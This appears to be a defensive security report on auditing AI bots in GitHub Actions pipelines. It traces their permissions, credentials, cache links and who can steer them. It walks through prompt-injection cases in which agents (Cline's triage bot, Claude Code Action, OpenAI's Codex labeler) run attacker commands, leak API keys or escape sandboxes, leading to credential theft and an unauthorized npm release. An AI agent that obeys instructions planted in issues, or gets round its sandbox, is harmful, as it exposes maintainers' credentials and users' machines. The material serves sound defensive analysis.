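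GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026. The new version passes the answer to the shell as a separate value, so the shell treats it as text. But correcting the template does not change the copies that projects have already made. When Wang and colleagues scanned public workflows for a study in May 2026, 93 of the 519 workflows their tool flagged (18%) still contained the older version.

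Many of those copies have probably stopped working since GitHub Models closed in July, but a maintainer may connect the bot to another provider without changing the last step. The new provider's API key would then be in the same job as the flawed command, even though each change seemed reasonable to the person who made it.

A flawed official example from Google, a workflow for sorting issues, spread in the same way as GitHub's template. More than 100 workflows had copied it or a close variant before Google corrected the original. A project that copies a file from a platform's own collection has some reason to think an expert has already checked it, so it has less reason to check the file again.

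An owner who moves an action's tag changes the code for everybody who uses that tag, which is how the altered changed-files reached so many pipelines within hours. A copied template has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't receive corrections unless somebody edits it. Unit 42 recommends that projects refer to an action by the exact identifier of one saved version, which nobody can later point at different code. That would have protected most users of changed-files, but a project that does this must also follow the action's security notices, because it will no longer receive corrections automatically.

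### Purpose against authority

Incident reports show how a small job comes to hold a powerful credential, but not how often this happens. Investigators write about attacks that somebody noticed, and they look hardest at those with many potential victims. They seldom describe jobs that held the same kinds of credentials for years without trouble. Three of the five cases here also came from a single attacker, so they are not independent evidence that the problem is common.

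The measured size of an incident depends on what investigators count. For the attack through reviewdog, Gil and colleagues counted the projects that could have been affected: about 3,000 direct dependents of the altered action and almost 160,000 at the third level of indirect dependence. The 218 repositories that leaked secrets through changed-files are a count of actual harm. None of these counts measures the share of all pipelines that have the same weakness.

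| Job or step | Stated purpose | Credentials within reach | What exposed them | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tj-actions/changed-files, March 2025 | List the files that a change touches | The job token and the job's secrets, including npm and cloud credentials in some projects | The attacker moved the action's version tags to altered code | Secrets leaked from 218 repositories; the attacker obtained a write token for a Coinbase project, which reported no damage |
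| Codecov's Bash Uploader, January to April 2021 | Send test coverage reports | Every credential in the pipeline's environment | The attacker altered the script with a storage key found in a public Docker image | The attacker took credentials from customers' pipelines |
| SpotBugs' sonar-findbugs workflow, December 2024 | Run the project's build script | A maintainer's personal access token | An outsider's pull request changed a script that the workflow ran | The attacker gained access to the main SpotBugs repository |
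| The changed-files project's own workflow, March 2025 | Check the project's code | The bot account's personal access token, with write access to the action | The workflow ran malicious code from an action it used indirectly | The attacker could change an action that over 23,000 repositories used |
| GitHub's issue-summary template, before late February 2026 | Post a short summary of a new issue | A job token with write access to issues, and any secrets that a project added | A stranger's issue could influence text that the workflow inserted into a command | Strangers could run commands on the runner; 93 flagged workflows still had the flaw after the fix |

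## Listing what a bot is permitted to do

An assessment starts by listing everything a bot's job can do directly. This takes four lists: the job token's permissions, the other credentials the job can use, the tools a language model may call, and any credentials that remain in the runner's files or memory. Each list covers the whole job because the job's steps share a runner.

### The job token's permissions

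The workflow file may contain a permissions block, either inside the job or at the top of the file, where it applies to every job without its own block. According to GitHub, a block that specifies any permission sets the rest to none. A block that grants only "issues: write" therefore gives no access to the code. But a single line in the block can grant write access to everything, so the assessor has to read the block, not just check that it exists.

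If there is no permissions block, the job gets the repository's default permissions, which the workflow file doesn't show. An owner can look them up in the repository's settings. The log of an earlier run also lists the permissions the token had.

The token's permissions can also depend on what triggers the workflow. GitHub normally reduces the token to read access when a workflow runs on a pull request from a public copy of the repository. It does not do this for the summary bot, even though a stranger can start that workflow by opening an issue. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* that even a comment on an issue could start a workflow with write access to the code.

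### GitHub's default and its history

The default permissions depend partly on a project's age. In the early years of GitHub Actions, every workflow received a token that could read and write almost everything in the repository (Houwing, 2026, *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*). In April 2021, GitHub introduced the permissions block and let owners choose between two defaults, a permissive one with read and write access to everything and a restricted one with read access to the code (GitHub, 2021). The permissive default stayed in place unless an owner changed it.

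In February 2023, GitHub (2023) called that default too permissive and changed it to a read-only token for new enterprises, organizations and repositories. Existing ones kept their settings. A new repository in an organization inherits the organization's setting, so a repository created in 2026 can still start with the permissive default if its organization is older than the change and never switched.

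GitHub changed several other defaults in 2026. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) summarizes those from March to July. For example, the standard action for fetching code no longer fetches an outsider's version under commonly exploited triggers unless a project opts out. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public repositories would block the trigger behind the SpotBugs theft unless a policy allows it. These changes make it harder for outsiders to exploit a powerful job, but they don't reduce a job token's permissions. In an old repository, a job without a permissions block may still have write access to the code.

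The list of possible permissions also grows. In 2026, GitHub added a permission that lets a job read alerts about vulnerable dependencies (GitHub, 2026), so an assessor who works from an old checklist may miss newer permissions.

### The summary bot's permissions

The summary bot needs only write access to issues on the repository. It does not need to read the code, because the event that starts the workflow includes the new issue's title and body. The table compares this access with the permissions block in GitHub's official template and with the permissive default that GitHub lists.

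| Resource | What the bot needs | Explicit block in the template | Permissive default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | Write | Write | Read and write |
| Code | None | Read | Read and write |
| Pull requests | None | None | Read and write |
| Packages | None | None | Read and write |
| Deployments | None | None | Read and write |
| Security findings | None | None | Read and write |

The template grants slightly more access than the task needs. Read access to the code is harmless in a public repository, which anyone can read, but could matter in a private one. The template also lets the token call GitHub Models, which no longer exists.

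Under the permissive default, the bot would post the same comments, so the maintainer couldn't tell from its behavior that it had extra permissions. With those permissions, either step could change the code or publish a package.

Under the restricted default, a bot without a permissions block could not post its comment, because that default gives no access to issues. The maintainer could fix this for the one bot by adding "issues: write" to its workflow file. Switching the repository back to the permissive default would also let the bot post, but it would give write access to every other workflow that lacks a permissions block.

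The permissions a job needs are harder to work out when it uses many outside actions. GitHub offers a tool that monitors a workflow as it runs and recommends the minimum permissions. Moazen and colleagues compared its recommendations with their own measurements and found that the two mostly agreed once reads of public data were left out. But the tool missed the permission that two jobs needed to publish container images, and it did not support actions packaged with Docker. Any such tool can also miss a permission that a job needs only under conditions that did not arise during the test. A maintainer can treat the recommended permissions as a first draft and check whether the job still works with them.

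### Secrets, personal tokens, apps and identity tokens

The second list begins with every secret that the workflow file mentions. If the workflow calls another workflow, the assessor has to read that file too, because the first may pass its secrets to the second. In its March roadmap for Actions, GitHub (2026) said that credentials flow broadly by default when one workflow calls another, and announced a feature that would tie a secret to particular branches, environments or workflows. If a project uses such limits, the assessor can record them next to the secret.

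For each secret, the assessor should find out who issued the credential, what it allows, which repositories or services it covers and when it expires, because the secret's name doesn't show what the credential can do. This matters most for personal access tokens. The SpotBugs token would have appeared in the workflow file only as the name of a secret, although it also gave access to the project's main repository. Its owner could have checked what it gave access to in their account settings.

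For a GitHub App, the assessor should list all the permissions that the owner accepted, even if the bot uses only a few. The app's installation tokens cover the repositories in their scope and expire after one hour (GitHub, 2026). But some workflows store the app's private key as a secret and use it to obtain these tokens. The list should include this key too, because anyone who copies it can keep requesting new tokens until the owner revokes it. The assessor can also check whether the app still needs all the permissions it requested. In October, GitHub (2026) introduced new app permissions so that developers could request fewer sensitive ones.

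If the job has the permission "id-token: write", the inventory has to include whatever the job can obtain with an identity token. The settings of the cloud provider or package registry that accepts the token determine what that is. A job that can exchange the token for permission to publish a package has a publishing credential, even if the project stores no password for the registry.

The summary bot's second list was empty while it used GitHub Models. A maintainer who now connects it to another provider will probably add an API key. With Copilot CLI, the job token can replace the key, but the token needs a permission to make Copilot requests. The main direct risk from either is that somebody uses the model at the project's expense. The risk would be greater if the maintainer reused a key that also gave access to the company's files or other services.

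### The tools a model may call

The summary bot's model has no tools, so its third list is empty. For an agent, the assessor should record what each tool can read, what it can change and where it can send information. A tool that opens pull requests, for example, lets the model use the token's write access.

Microsoft observed a bot with this kind of access in a copy of a large open-source documentation project. The bot tried to resolve new issues, and its model could search the repository, read files and open pull requests. Someone opened an issue that looked like a feature request but contained instructions for the model. The bot followed them, then wrote and proposed a change that would have run malicious code in the browsers of visitors to the documentation site. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to test attacks. A maintainer or another automated process would still have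 had to accept the change before it could affect anyone.

The configuration of an agentic workflow may also define tools and permissions outside the main job. GitHub Agentic Workflows separates reading from writing by default, but InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that its protections don't cover write permissions a maintainer grants directly or custom jobs a maintainer adds. The assessor therefore has to list what each job is permitted to do and can't rely on the product's default.

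### Credentials left on the runner

A step may be able to use a credential that nobody gave it. Moazen and colleagues explain that the standard action for fetching code stores its credential in Git's configuration so that later commands can use it. This helps a step that has to save a change, but other steps in the job can read the same configuration.

Koishybayev and colleagues found a more general problem. When a workflow used secrets, GitHub placed the decrypted values in files on the runner that every step of the job could read. In their sample, maintainers had passed secrets directly to about 4,500 outside actions. About 5,700 actions could read secrets that nobody had passed to them. GitHub told the researchers in 2022 that this was intentional and that it planned to restrict access. In 2025, the altered changed-files action still found credentials by reading the runner's memory.

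It is therefore safest to assume that every step can obtain every secret the job uses. If the summary bot's first step receives an API key, the assessor should list the key for the second step too.

A project that supplies its own runner should also check whether files or programs from one job remain on the machine, where they could affect the next job. Koishybayev and colleagues found 565 public repositories that used their own runners. In 292 of them, a pull request could start a workflow on those runners. The true numbers were probably higher, because projects can give their runners names that the search would not recognize.

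### How a file reader can expose a credential

An agent that can read files but not change them can still be unsafe on a runner, though many people would consider it safe. Microsoft showed this in a June 2026 study of Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside a workflow.

Anthropic had anticipated that an outsider might trick the agent into running harmful shell commands. When people without write access could start the workflow, the action ran the agent's shell commands in a sandbox, which restricted their access to the rest of the machine. It also removed credentials from the commands' environment variables.

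The file-reading tool did not have this protection. It ran inside the agent's own process, whose environment variables included the Anthropic API key needed to call the model. The operating system exposed those variables as a file, which the tool could open.

The researchers tested this in a lab with the protection for shell commands switched on. They wrote a prompt injection of the kind an outsider could put in an issue or a comment, and the agent read the file and revealed the key. Neither the model's training to withhold credentials nor GitHub's automatic search for exposed secrets prevented the leak. The agent might have found other credentials in the same place.

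An attacker would also have needed a way to receive the key. Depending on the workflow, the agent could have posted it in a comment, sent it to a website or written it to a public log. An outsider could therefore have used text to obtain the agent's private credentials without having write access to the code.

Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5 in Claude Code version 2.1.128 by blocking access to the sensitive files. An assessor should check that a workflow uses that version or later. But the fix covers only Claude Code, and other agents may have file-reading tools that run in a process with access to their credentials. The inventory should list the process each tool runs in and what else that process can access.

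The summary bot avoids this risk as long as its model only takes in and returns text. If a maintainer replaces the model call with an agent, the bot may still post the same one-sentence summaries, but the same process could now have both a file reader and an API key.

Microsoft recommends checking the finished lists against the Agents Rule of Two. A workflow with a language model should have at most two of these three things: untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. So an agent that reads strangers' issues and posts comments should not have access to secrets. That is hard to achieve if the agent has to hold the key to its model.

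### How common excess permissions are

The oldest and most alarming estimate comes from Koishybayev and colleagues, who examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and concluded that 99.8% had excessive permissions. They looked for permissions blocks, found them in only about 900 workflows, and classed the rest as overprivileged because the default at the time was write access.

This was a reasonable warning about the default, but the researchers did not compare each workflow's permissions with its needs. They had selected repositories in which GitHub's workflow bot had created events between 2019 and July 2021, so many of the workflows probably needed some write access. The permissions block was only about three months old when that period ended, and few maintainers had had time to adopt it. A workflow file also doesn't show whether an owner had chosen the restricted default.

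For the current version of *Granite*, which first appeared in December 2025, Moazen and colleagues collected 500 workflows in October 2026, starting with the repositories that had the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). They used a StepSecurity database to estimate which permissions each action needs, then added these up for each job. They called a job overprivileged if the total included a permission that at least one of its steps didn't need. Of the 12,915 jobs in the workflows, 5,986 (46.3%) were overprivileged.

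The definition explains much of the result. A job with one step can't be overprivileged in this sense, and the researchers had to leave out actions that were missing from the database. Of the 6,175 jobs with at least two assessable steps, about 97% were overprivileged. The 46.3% figure is lower because its total also includes jobs with one assessable step or none.

The researchers also ran 39 of the overprivileged jobs and recorded which permissions each step used. In 38 of them, at least one step did not use all the permissions the job needed. But some of the excess was permission to read things that anyone can read on a public repository. Leaving out three such permissions, only 14 of the 39 jobs were still overprivileged. This test supports the estimate from the database, but it can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose only jobs they had already classed as overprivileged.

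The difference between 99.8% and 46.3% doesn't show that the problem shrank. The first study counted workflows in a very large sample, and the second counted jobs in popular projects. More importantly, the studies used different criteria, so the same job could get opposite results. A job with one step and no permissions block would count as overprivileged in the first study but not in the second. The activeadmin example, with its carefully written block and three steps, would count as overprivileged only in the second.

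*Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Huang and Lin, 2025) compared the 2022 and 2024 versions of the same 18,938 workflows. The share without a permissions block fell from 84.7% to 74.9%, and the share that set permissions for individual jobs rose from 6.3% to 9.5%. Maintainers improved, but about three quarters of the workflows still relied on the default in 2024. The workflows came from active projects with at least 100 stars, and the study left out any that were new or had disappeared by 2024. It also recorded only whether a block existed, not how narrow it was or whether the default that applied without one was permissive.

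Automatic scanners present the same difficulty with definitions. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) compared such tools on 596 workflows and found that they use different definitions of the same weaknesses and report very different numbers of them. To see whether a project has improved, a maintainer should use the same scanner with the same settings before and after any changes. A report with no warnings doesn't replace the inventory, since the scanner may not check for a given problem.

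### Influence on other jobs

Even a complete list of a bot's permissions omits what the bot can cause through other steps and jobs. Moazen and colleagues point out that, within a single job, a step with no write access can alter a file that a later step, which has write access, then saves to the repository.

The cache allowed the same thing between jobs. In 2024, according to Houwing, the security researcher Adnan Khan demonstrated an attack on releases that started from a workflow with no secrets and a read-only job token. The attack planted altered files in the cache, and the release workflow later reused them. The first workflow would have looked harmless in an inventory, because its access to the cache came from a separate token that the permissions block did not list.

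GitHub closed part of this route in June 2026. If people without write access can start a workflow, that workflow can now read the main branch's cache but not write to it (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This includes the summary bot, since anyone can open an issue. Workflows that only trusted people can start may still write to the cache, so a compromised action in one of them could plant files for a release job to use.

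## Tracing what a bot can reach indirectly

The second step of the assessment is to estimate the bot's authority by extending the list of permissions. The assessor works out what each entry on the list can influence and adds that to the list. At Cline, an open-source coding tool, a bot that sorted new issues had a tightly restricted job token, but three rounds of tracing lead from the bot to releases that millions of developers could have installed.

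### The procedure

1. List everything the bot can use directly: permissions, credentials, tools and anything left on the runner.
2. For each entry, add every job, store and account that it can influence.
3. Add the permissions, credentials and tools that those new entries hold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new entries until a round adds nothing.

One job can influence another by starting it or by changing something the other job will read or run. A credential can influence whatever it gives access to.

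Let R₀ be the starting list. For any list R, let N(R) be everything that the entries in R can influence, plus whatever those things hold. Each round computes Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ N(Rₖ), and the trace ends when Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ. The trace always ends because entries are never removed and a project has a finite number of jobs, stores and accounts. The final list is the same whichever entry the assessor examines first.

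The hard part is deciding what counts as influence. Counting every possible connection gives Miller's upper bound from connections alone, which misses nothing but may show every bot in the repository as able to publish. The assessor can narrow this result by reading the code along each path. For example, the cache can't influence a release job that never uses it, and a script that only compares a label with a fixed word can't pass on a stranger's instructions. The assessor can't rule out influence in this way for an agent that can run commands.

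Some links work only under a condition, such as a maintainer's approval. Recording the condition next to the link is better than removing the link, since another route may avoid the condition.

The trace is usually short for the summary bot. The bot can post comments, so the assessor looks for anything that reads comments. A comment posted with the job token doesn't start a new workflow. But if a maintainer later asks a coding agent to fix the reported bug, the agent may read the whole discussion, including the bot's summary. In that case, the assessor adds the agent and its credentials to the list.

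A project with dozens of bots can save time by tracing backward from its publishing credentials. The assessor finds the jobs that can use the credentials, then what those jobs read or run, then the people and bots that can change it. Tracing forward from any bot found this way would lead to the same credentials.

### Links that a permissions list leaves out

The cache is the easiest link to miss because the permissions block does not cover it. GitHub automatically gives every workflow run a cache credential, so a workflow can use the cache even if its file never mentions caching. In cache poisoning, which Adnan Khan demonstrated in 2024, an attacker plants altered files in the cache for a more privileged job to reuse.

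Jobs also exchange build artifacts, which are files that one job uploads for another job or a person to download. If a release job publishes a program that a test job compiled, anyone who controls the test job can control what gets released. Jobs and steps can pass each other short values too, such as a list of labels.

Wang and colleagues tested how much their scanner depended on following such values. It had found 496 workflows that they confirmed as exploitable. When they stopped it from following data between steps, between jobs and into other workflows, it found only 89 of them. Much of the drop is due to one design, because 393 of the 496 workflows used the GitHub action behind the flawed summary template, which passes a model's answer to a later step. Even so, a reviewer who reads each step separately would probably miss many of the same cases.

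One workflow can also start another. GitHub can run a workflow when another finishes, or when somebody adds a label or publishes a release. The later workflow may have secrets that the earlier one lacks, so the assessor should compare what each job can change with the triggers of all the other workflows.

Shared bot accounts connect repositories. *Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories* (Singh, 2026) describes an attacker who used two bot accounts of the infrastructure software company HashiCorp to push workflows and test files that stole pipeline secrets. Nobody had to merge the code because, as with SpotBugs, write access to a branch was enough to get it onto a runner. If a bot holds a shared account's token, the assessor has to include every repository that account can write to in the bot's reach.

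Finally, some registries tie a publishing token to the publisher (the person or company that releases the software) instead of to a single product. A token stored for a test version can then also release the main product.

### Cline's triage bot, round by round

Developers use Cline as a code editor extension or a command-line tool. The project publishes the extension in the Visual Studio Code Marketplace and OpenVSX catalogs, and the command-line tool through npm. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude Code sorted and answered new issues.

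Khan later found a flaw in this workflow, which *Clinejection* (2026) describes. The table applies the tracing procedure to that description.

| Round | Entry examined | What it could influence | Added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The triage job | | A job token that could read the code and write to issues, an Anthropic API key, and tools for running commands and editing files |
| 1 | The ability to run commands | The cache of the main branch | Stored libraries that other jobs reuse |
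| 2 | The stored libraries | Two nightly release workflows | Publishing credentials for the Marketplace, OpenVSX and npm |
| 3 | The nightly publishing credentials | Products with the same publisher or package name | Production releases of the extension and the command-line tool |
| 4 | Production releases | Computers that install or automatically update Cline | Whatever the users of those computers can access |

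The job token alone could not have changed Cline's code. But anyone with a GitHub account could start the bot by opening an issue, and the workflow copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt. A stranger could write a title that led the agent to run a program of their choice on the runner. When Khan tested this in a copy of the repository, the agent ran the program every time.

In round 1, a program on the runner could use the same cache as every other workflow on the main branch. GitHub does not let a job overwrite a cache entry, and the bot lacked permission to delete one. However, GitHub removes old entries when the cache exceeds its storage limit. It used to do this once every 24 hours, but on November 20, 2025, a month before the bot was introduced, it began removing them immediately. Khan explains that this change made cache poisoning much easier for a job that can't delete entries.

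Round 2 depends on Cline's nightly workflows, which published early versions for testing and used the cache to save time. Altered libraries in the cache could therefore run in a job with publishing credentials. An assessor who checked only the production release workflow would have missed this, because that workflow did not use the cache.

In round 3, the nightly credentials turn out to be as powerful as the production ones. The Marketplace and OpenVSX tie a token to the publisher, and Cline published the nightly and production versions of its extension under one identity. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline released both versions of its command-line tool in the same package. Giving the nightly workflows separate secrets would not have helped, because any token that could publish the nightly version could also publish the production version.

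The trace could continue into the users' own projects, since an editor extension runs with its user's full permissions. The maintainers can stop at round 4, because by then the trace has shown that the bot can run code on other people's computers.

### From the bug report to an unauthorized release

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting form and by email. Khan wrote again a week later, sent a message to Cline's chief executive on January 18 and made a final attempt on February 7. None of this led Cline to fix the flaw.

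Khan published it on February 9. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It also stopped the publishing workflows from using the cache.

The next day, an anonymous emailer claimed to Khan to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan forwarded the information. Cline replied on February 11 that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and revoked the old ones. It had also checked every release from December 21 to February 9, including 41 versions on npm, and found no unauthorized releases.

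The reply was wrong about the npm token. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The maintainers had checked npm's page for the organization's tokens, which showed no active tokens and did not list the exposed one.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, an unknown person used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The package was the same as the previous release except for an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that Cline's users had not asked for.

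Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., marked version 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later and revoked the correct token. The unauthorized version had been available for about eight hours, and StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded about 4,000 times. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the incident did not affect the editor extensions.

Cline had told Khan that a maintainer had to approve its production releases, which reduced the exposure. But this requirement could not stop someone from publishing directly to npm with a stolen token. StepSecurity found that a user account had published version 2.3.0 manually. The package also lacked a provenance attestation, the signed record that connects Cline's legitimate releases to their source code and build pipeline.

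Cline emphasizes that the release contained no malicious code, and its advisory rated the severity as low. In his forensic report *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Michael Bargury instead considers the incident as severe as such incidents get. The harm was limited mainly because the attacker chose to install a legitimate program. The attacker could have used the same token to deliver any program to the same users.

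### Evidence that the attacker used the triage bot

The triage bot is the likely entry point. Khan checked the public records of Cline's pipeline and found suspicious failures in the nightly workflows between January 31 and February 3. The failures matched the traces left by Khan's tool for demonstrating cache poisoning, which anyone can download. At the time, Khan called the triage bot the most obvious route but could not tell whether the attacker had used it.

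Bargury found stronger evidence in GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. Early on January 28 (UTC), an account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation copied Cline's repository. Twelve minutes later, the account opened an issue with a prompt injection in the title. It closed the issue after about five minutes and changed the title to "user error". Somebody later deleted the issue, but the archive had kept the original.

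This was 12 days before Khan's public disclosure. Khan had tested the flaw in a public copy of Cline's repository, where anyone could read the test issues from January 2. The attacker's title closely resembled them, and Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the flaw by watching Khan's public activity. The same account had tried a different attack on a test repository of the software company New Relic, so Bargury suspects the attacker was a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards.

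The path from the runner through the cache to the npm token is a reconstruction, because Bargury could not recover the script that the attacker's program downloaded. Cline describes only what an attacker "could" do and does not confirm that anyone took this path. Bargury's earlier note, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, therefore goes slightly too far in calling the issue the confirmed entry point. Still, the injected issue, the failed nightly runs and the later use of the npm token fit together well, and Khan also presumes that the person who published version 2.3.0 had exploited this flaw.

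The bot had a path to the publishing credentials from the day Cline added it, so the result of the trace is the same whether or not this attacker was the one who used that path.

### Ultralytics, a precedent without a language model

In December 2024, an attacker took a similar path through the pipeline of Ultralytics, a Python library for AI with almost 60 million downloads, according to Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. The attacker exploited a script injection flaw in a workflow, which let text from an outsider become part of a script. Someone had already reported the flaw.

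The runner executed the outsider's text directly, so the attack didn't require a language model to misunderstand anything. After that, the path was much the same as at Cline. *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* (Gooding, 2024) reports that the first two malicious releases relied on cache poisoning. These releases contained code that mined cryptocurrency at the users' expense.

According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first malicious version appeared on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, on the evening of December 4 (UTC) and stayed there for about 12 hours. The attacker published another less than four hours after the first was removed, and that one stayed up for an hour.

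On December 7, the attacker published two more malicious versions, this time directly to PyPI instead of through the project's pipeline. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker had obtained the project's PyPI token after compromising its workflows. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, blames the project's failure to replace tokens that the attack had already exposed.

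Cline made a related mistake 14 months later, although it had tried to revoke its token. In both projects, the stolen credential still worked after the maintainers had dealt with the original route. A trace is also useful after an attack because it lists every credential the attacker may have copied.

The comparison also helps separate the model's contribution from the pipeline's. At Cline, the language model let strangers run code on the runner, and the shared cache and broad publishing credentials extended that access to publishing software. Such a cache and such credentials can be just as dangerous in a project that uses no AI.

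### OpenAI's issue labeler

The bot that labeled issues for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was more restricted than Cline's. In *Issue Labeler*, OpenAI's workflow file from before the fix, the job that ran Codex could only read the code. Codex suggested labels, and a separate job applied them. Codex also ran inside a sandbox.

But the file let any GitHub user start the agent by opening an issue. OpenAI's guide to using Codex in workflows, *Codex GitHub Action*, advises projects to limit who can start it.

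In May 2026, Wang and colleagues used this workflow as their main example of a vulnerable design. They pointed out that the text of an issue could steer the agent, whose answer then determined what the labeling job did. OpenAI had acknowledged their report, but the paper did not list the flaw as fixed. The study excluded cache poisoning and sandbox escapes, so it did not examine how much further an attacker might get.

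Six months later, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described a path from the labeler to the official Codex package on npm. Both researchers work for Depi, which sells a platform for finding such paths. The platform had flagged the labeler, but Depi's customers had assumed the warning was a false alarm.

The researchers found a way out of the agent's sandbox that let them read credentials from the runner's memory. An attacker could have used one of these, the cache credential, to pass altered files into a more privileged build workflow, and from there created a fake release. If a maintainer deleted that release, the deletion would have started another workflow, which could obtain an OIDC identity token that npm accepts for publishing.

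The path did not need a stored npm token, so an assessor who searched only for stored secrets would have missed it. The last step also depended on a maintainer doing sensible, ordinary cleanup, which is a good reason to include cleanup among the events that can start a workflow.

Worty and Madder write that the flaw let them gain control over OpenAI's publishing pipeline, but they demonstrated less than that. *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* ("The Codex sandbox did not hold the AI agent"), a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), explains that they ran commands and extracted tokens in their own test environment. They did not publish a malicious version of Codex. They also tested the escape with a sandbox that allowed the agent to write files, while OpenAI's public configuration used a read-only one. Nobody has fully shown that the whole path worked in OpenAI's original setup.

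Depi reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports for companies. OpenAI paid an initial reward of $1,000 and corrected the configuration. The public workflow now calls a model with no tools for running commands, which removes the first step in the path. Antipov reported the correction on November 15, 2026, but does not say when OpenAI made it. There is no sign that anyone tampered with the official package, and Codex users do not need to install a fix.

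### Later changes to GitHub's cache

On June 26, 2026, GitHub began blocking writes to the main branch's cache from workflows that outsiders can start. This change would have blocked round 1 of the Cline trace. If a job in such a workflow tries to save files there, GitHub logs a warning and lets the job continue without saving them.

The change also limits Depi's path, which began with an issue and needed to write to the cache. But workflows that start on a schedule, by hand or when somebody pushes code can still write to the main branch's cache.

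trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* examines an attack from before the change, in which an outsider's pull request led to altered files in a cache that a release workflow used. The article warns that projects remain exposed if an outsider's input can reach a trusted workflow that writes to the cache. Projects that run GitHub on their own servers may also lack the new restriction.

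Such an attack is hard to detect afterward. A poisoned entry looks like any other in the cache list, and GitHub's audit log did not record when the attacker's files entered the cache. The provenance attestation did not help either, because it correctly recorded that the project's own pipeline had built the package. At Cline, the missing attestation was a warning sign only because the attacker had published outside the pipeline.

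GitHub has also proposed a setting called cache-mode, which would let maintainers choose write, read or no access to the cache for a workflow or a single job. In July 2026, GitHub added support for it to the standard cache action. Where the setting is available, a maintainer can prevent a bot from affecting a release job through the cache by stopping the bot from writing to it or the release job from reading it.

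Even if nobody had edited Cline's workflow file, the bot's authority would have changed over time because GitHub's rules changed. Poisoning the cache from such a bot was difficult until November 2025, fairly easy from then until late June 2026, and blocked after that. An assessor should date each trace and repeat it whenever GitHub changes its rules or the project adds a bot or a credential.

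## Finding out who can steer a bot

The third step of the assessment is to find out who can direct the bot. Cline's triage bot had a path to its publishing credentials, which was dangerous mainly because anyone with a GitHub account could direct the bot. A release bot adds little risk if it takes input only from maintainers who already publish releases, but if it takes input from strangers, it could let them publish too.

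### Three questions for each trigger

A workflow can have several triggers, and the assessor should ask three questions about each one:

1. Who can cause it?
2. Whose text does the bot read when it runs?
3. Does that text reach a model's instructions or a later script?

| Bot | Who can start it | Whose text it reads | Where the text goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue summary | Anyone who can open an issue | The issue's author | A model's prompt, then a comment |
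| "Help wanted" script | Anyone who can add labels | Only the label's name | A comparison with a fixed word |
| Google's scheduled issue sorter | A timer | The authors of all the issues waiting for labels | A model's prompt, then a script that sets labels |
| Pull request reviewer | Anyone who can open a pull request | The pull request's author | A model's prompt and, in some cases, its standing instructions |

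Strangers normally can't add labels or start a workflow by hand, but other bots may be able to. If a labeling bot uses a personal access token, whoever steers that bot may also be able to start the "help wanted" script.

A workflow or an action can restrict who starts it. By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions run only for people with write access to the repository, but each has a setting that lets anyone start it. Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, a warning that the security company Aikido published in December 2025, calls Anthropic's version of this setting "extremely dangerous". A project can also require a maintainer to approve each run. As Isbarov and colleagues point out, this requirement protects the project only when the maintainer refuses a run, because an approved run is as exposed as any other.

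It's best to check the answer to the first question from an account without special rights. Isbarov and colleagues tested an attack, suggested by a language model, in which a bot that repairs failed tests moved a release tag to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started from an outsider's account. The workflow checked for information that GitHub leaves out when a pull request comes from a copy of the repository.

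People who can't start a bot may still be able to write text that it reads. Strangers can't start Google's scheduled sorter, for example, but it reads what they have written since its last run. The text can also come from less obvious places than issues and comments. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker quoted in InfoQ (2026), lists branch names and file names among the ways outside text enters a pipeline.

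### Two ways to steer a labeling bot

OpenAI's issue labeler used two jobs to label new issues. The first gave an agent a prompt containing the maintainer's request and the issue's title and body, and the agent answered with a list of labels. The second read the list and applied the labels. Wang and colleagues use this bot to explain two paths from a stranger's text to an action in the repository.

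The paper calls the first path prompt-to-agent. If the agent treats part of the issue as instructions, it may use its tools for the stranger's purposes before it returns any answer. The possible harm depends on those tools and the credentials they can access.

On the second path, prompt-to-script, a stranger influences the model's answer, and a script then acts on that answer. The second job is ordinary code that never reads the issue, but it applies whatever labels the agent lists. This path exists even if the model has no tools. How much a stranger gains depends on how the script handles the answer. The script in OpenAI's labeler passed each label on as text, so a stranger could influence which label it applied but could not add a command. GitHub's summary template did not keep the answer separate from commands in this way.

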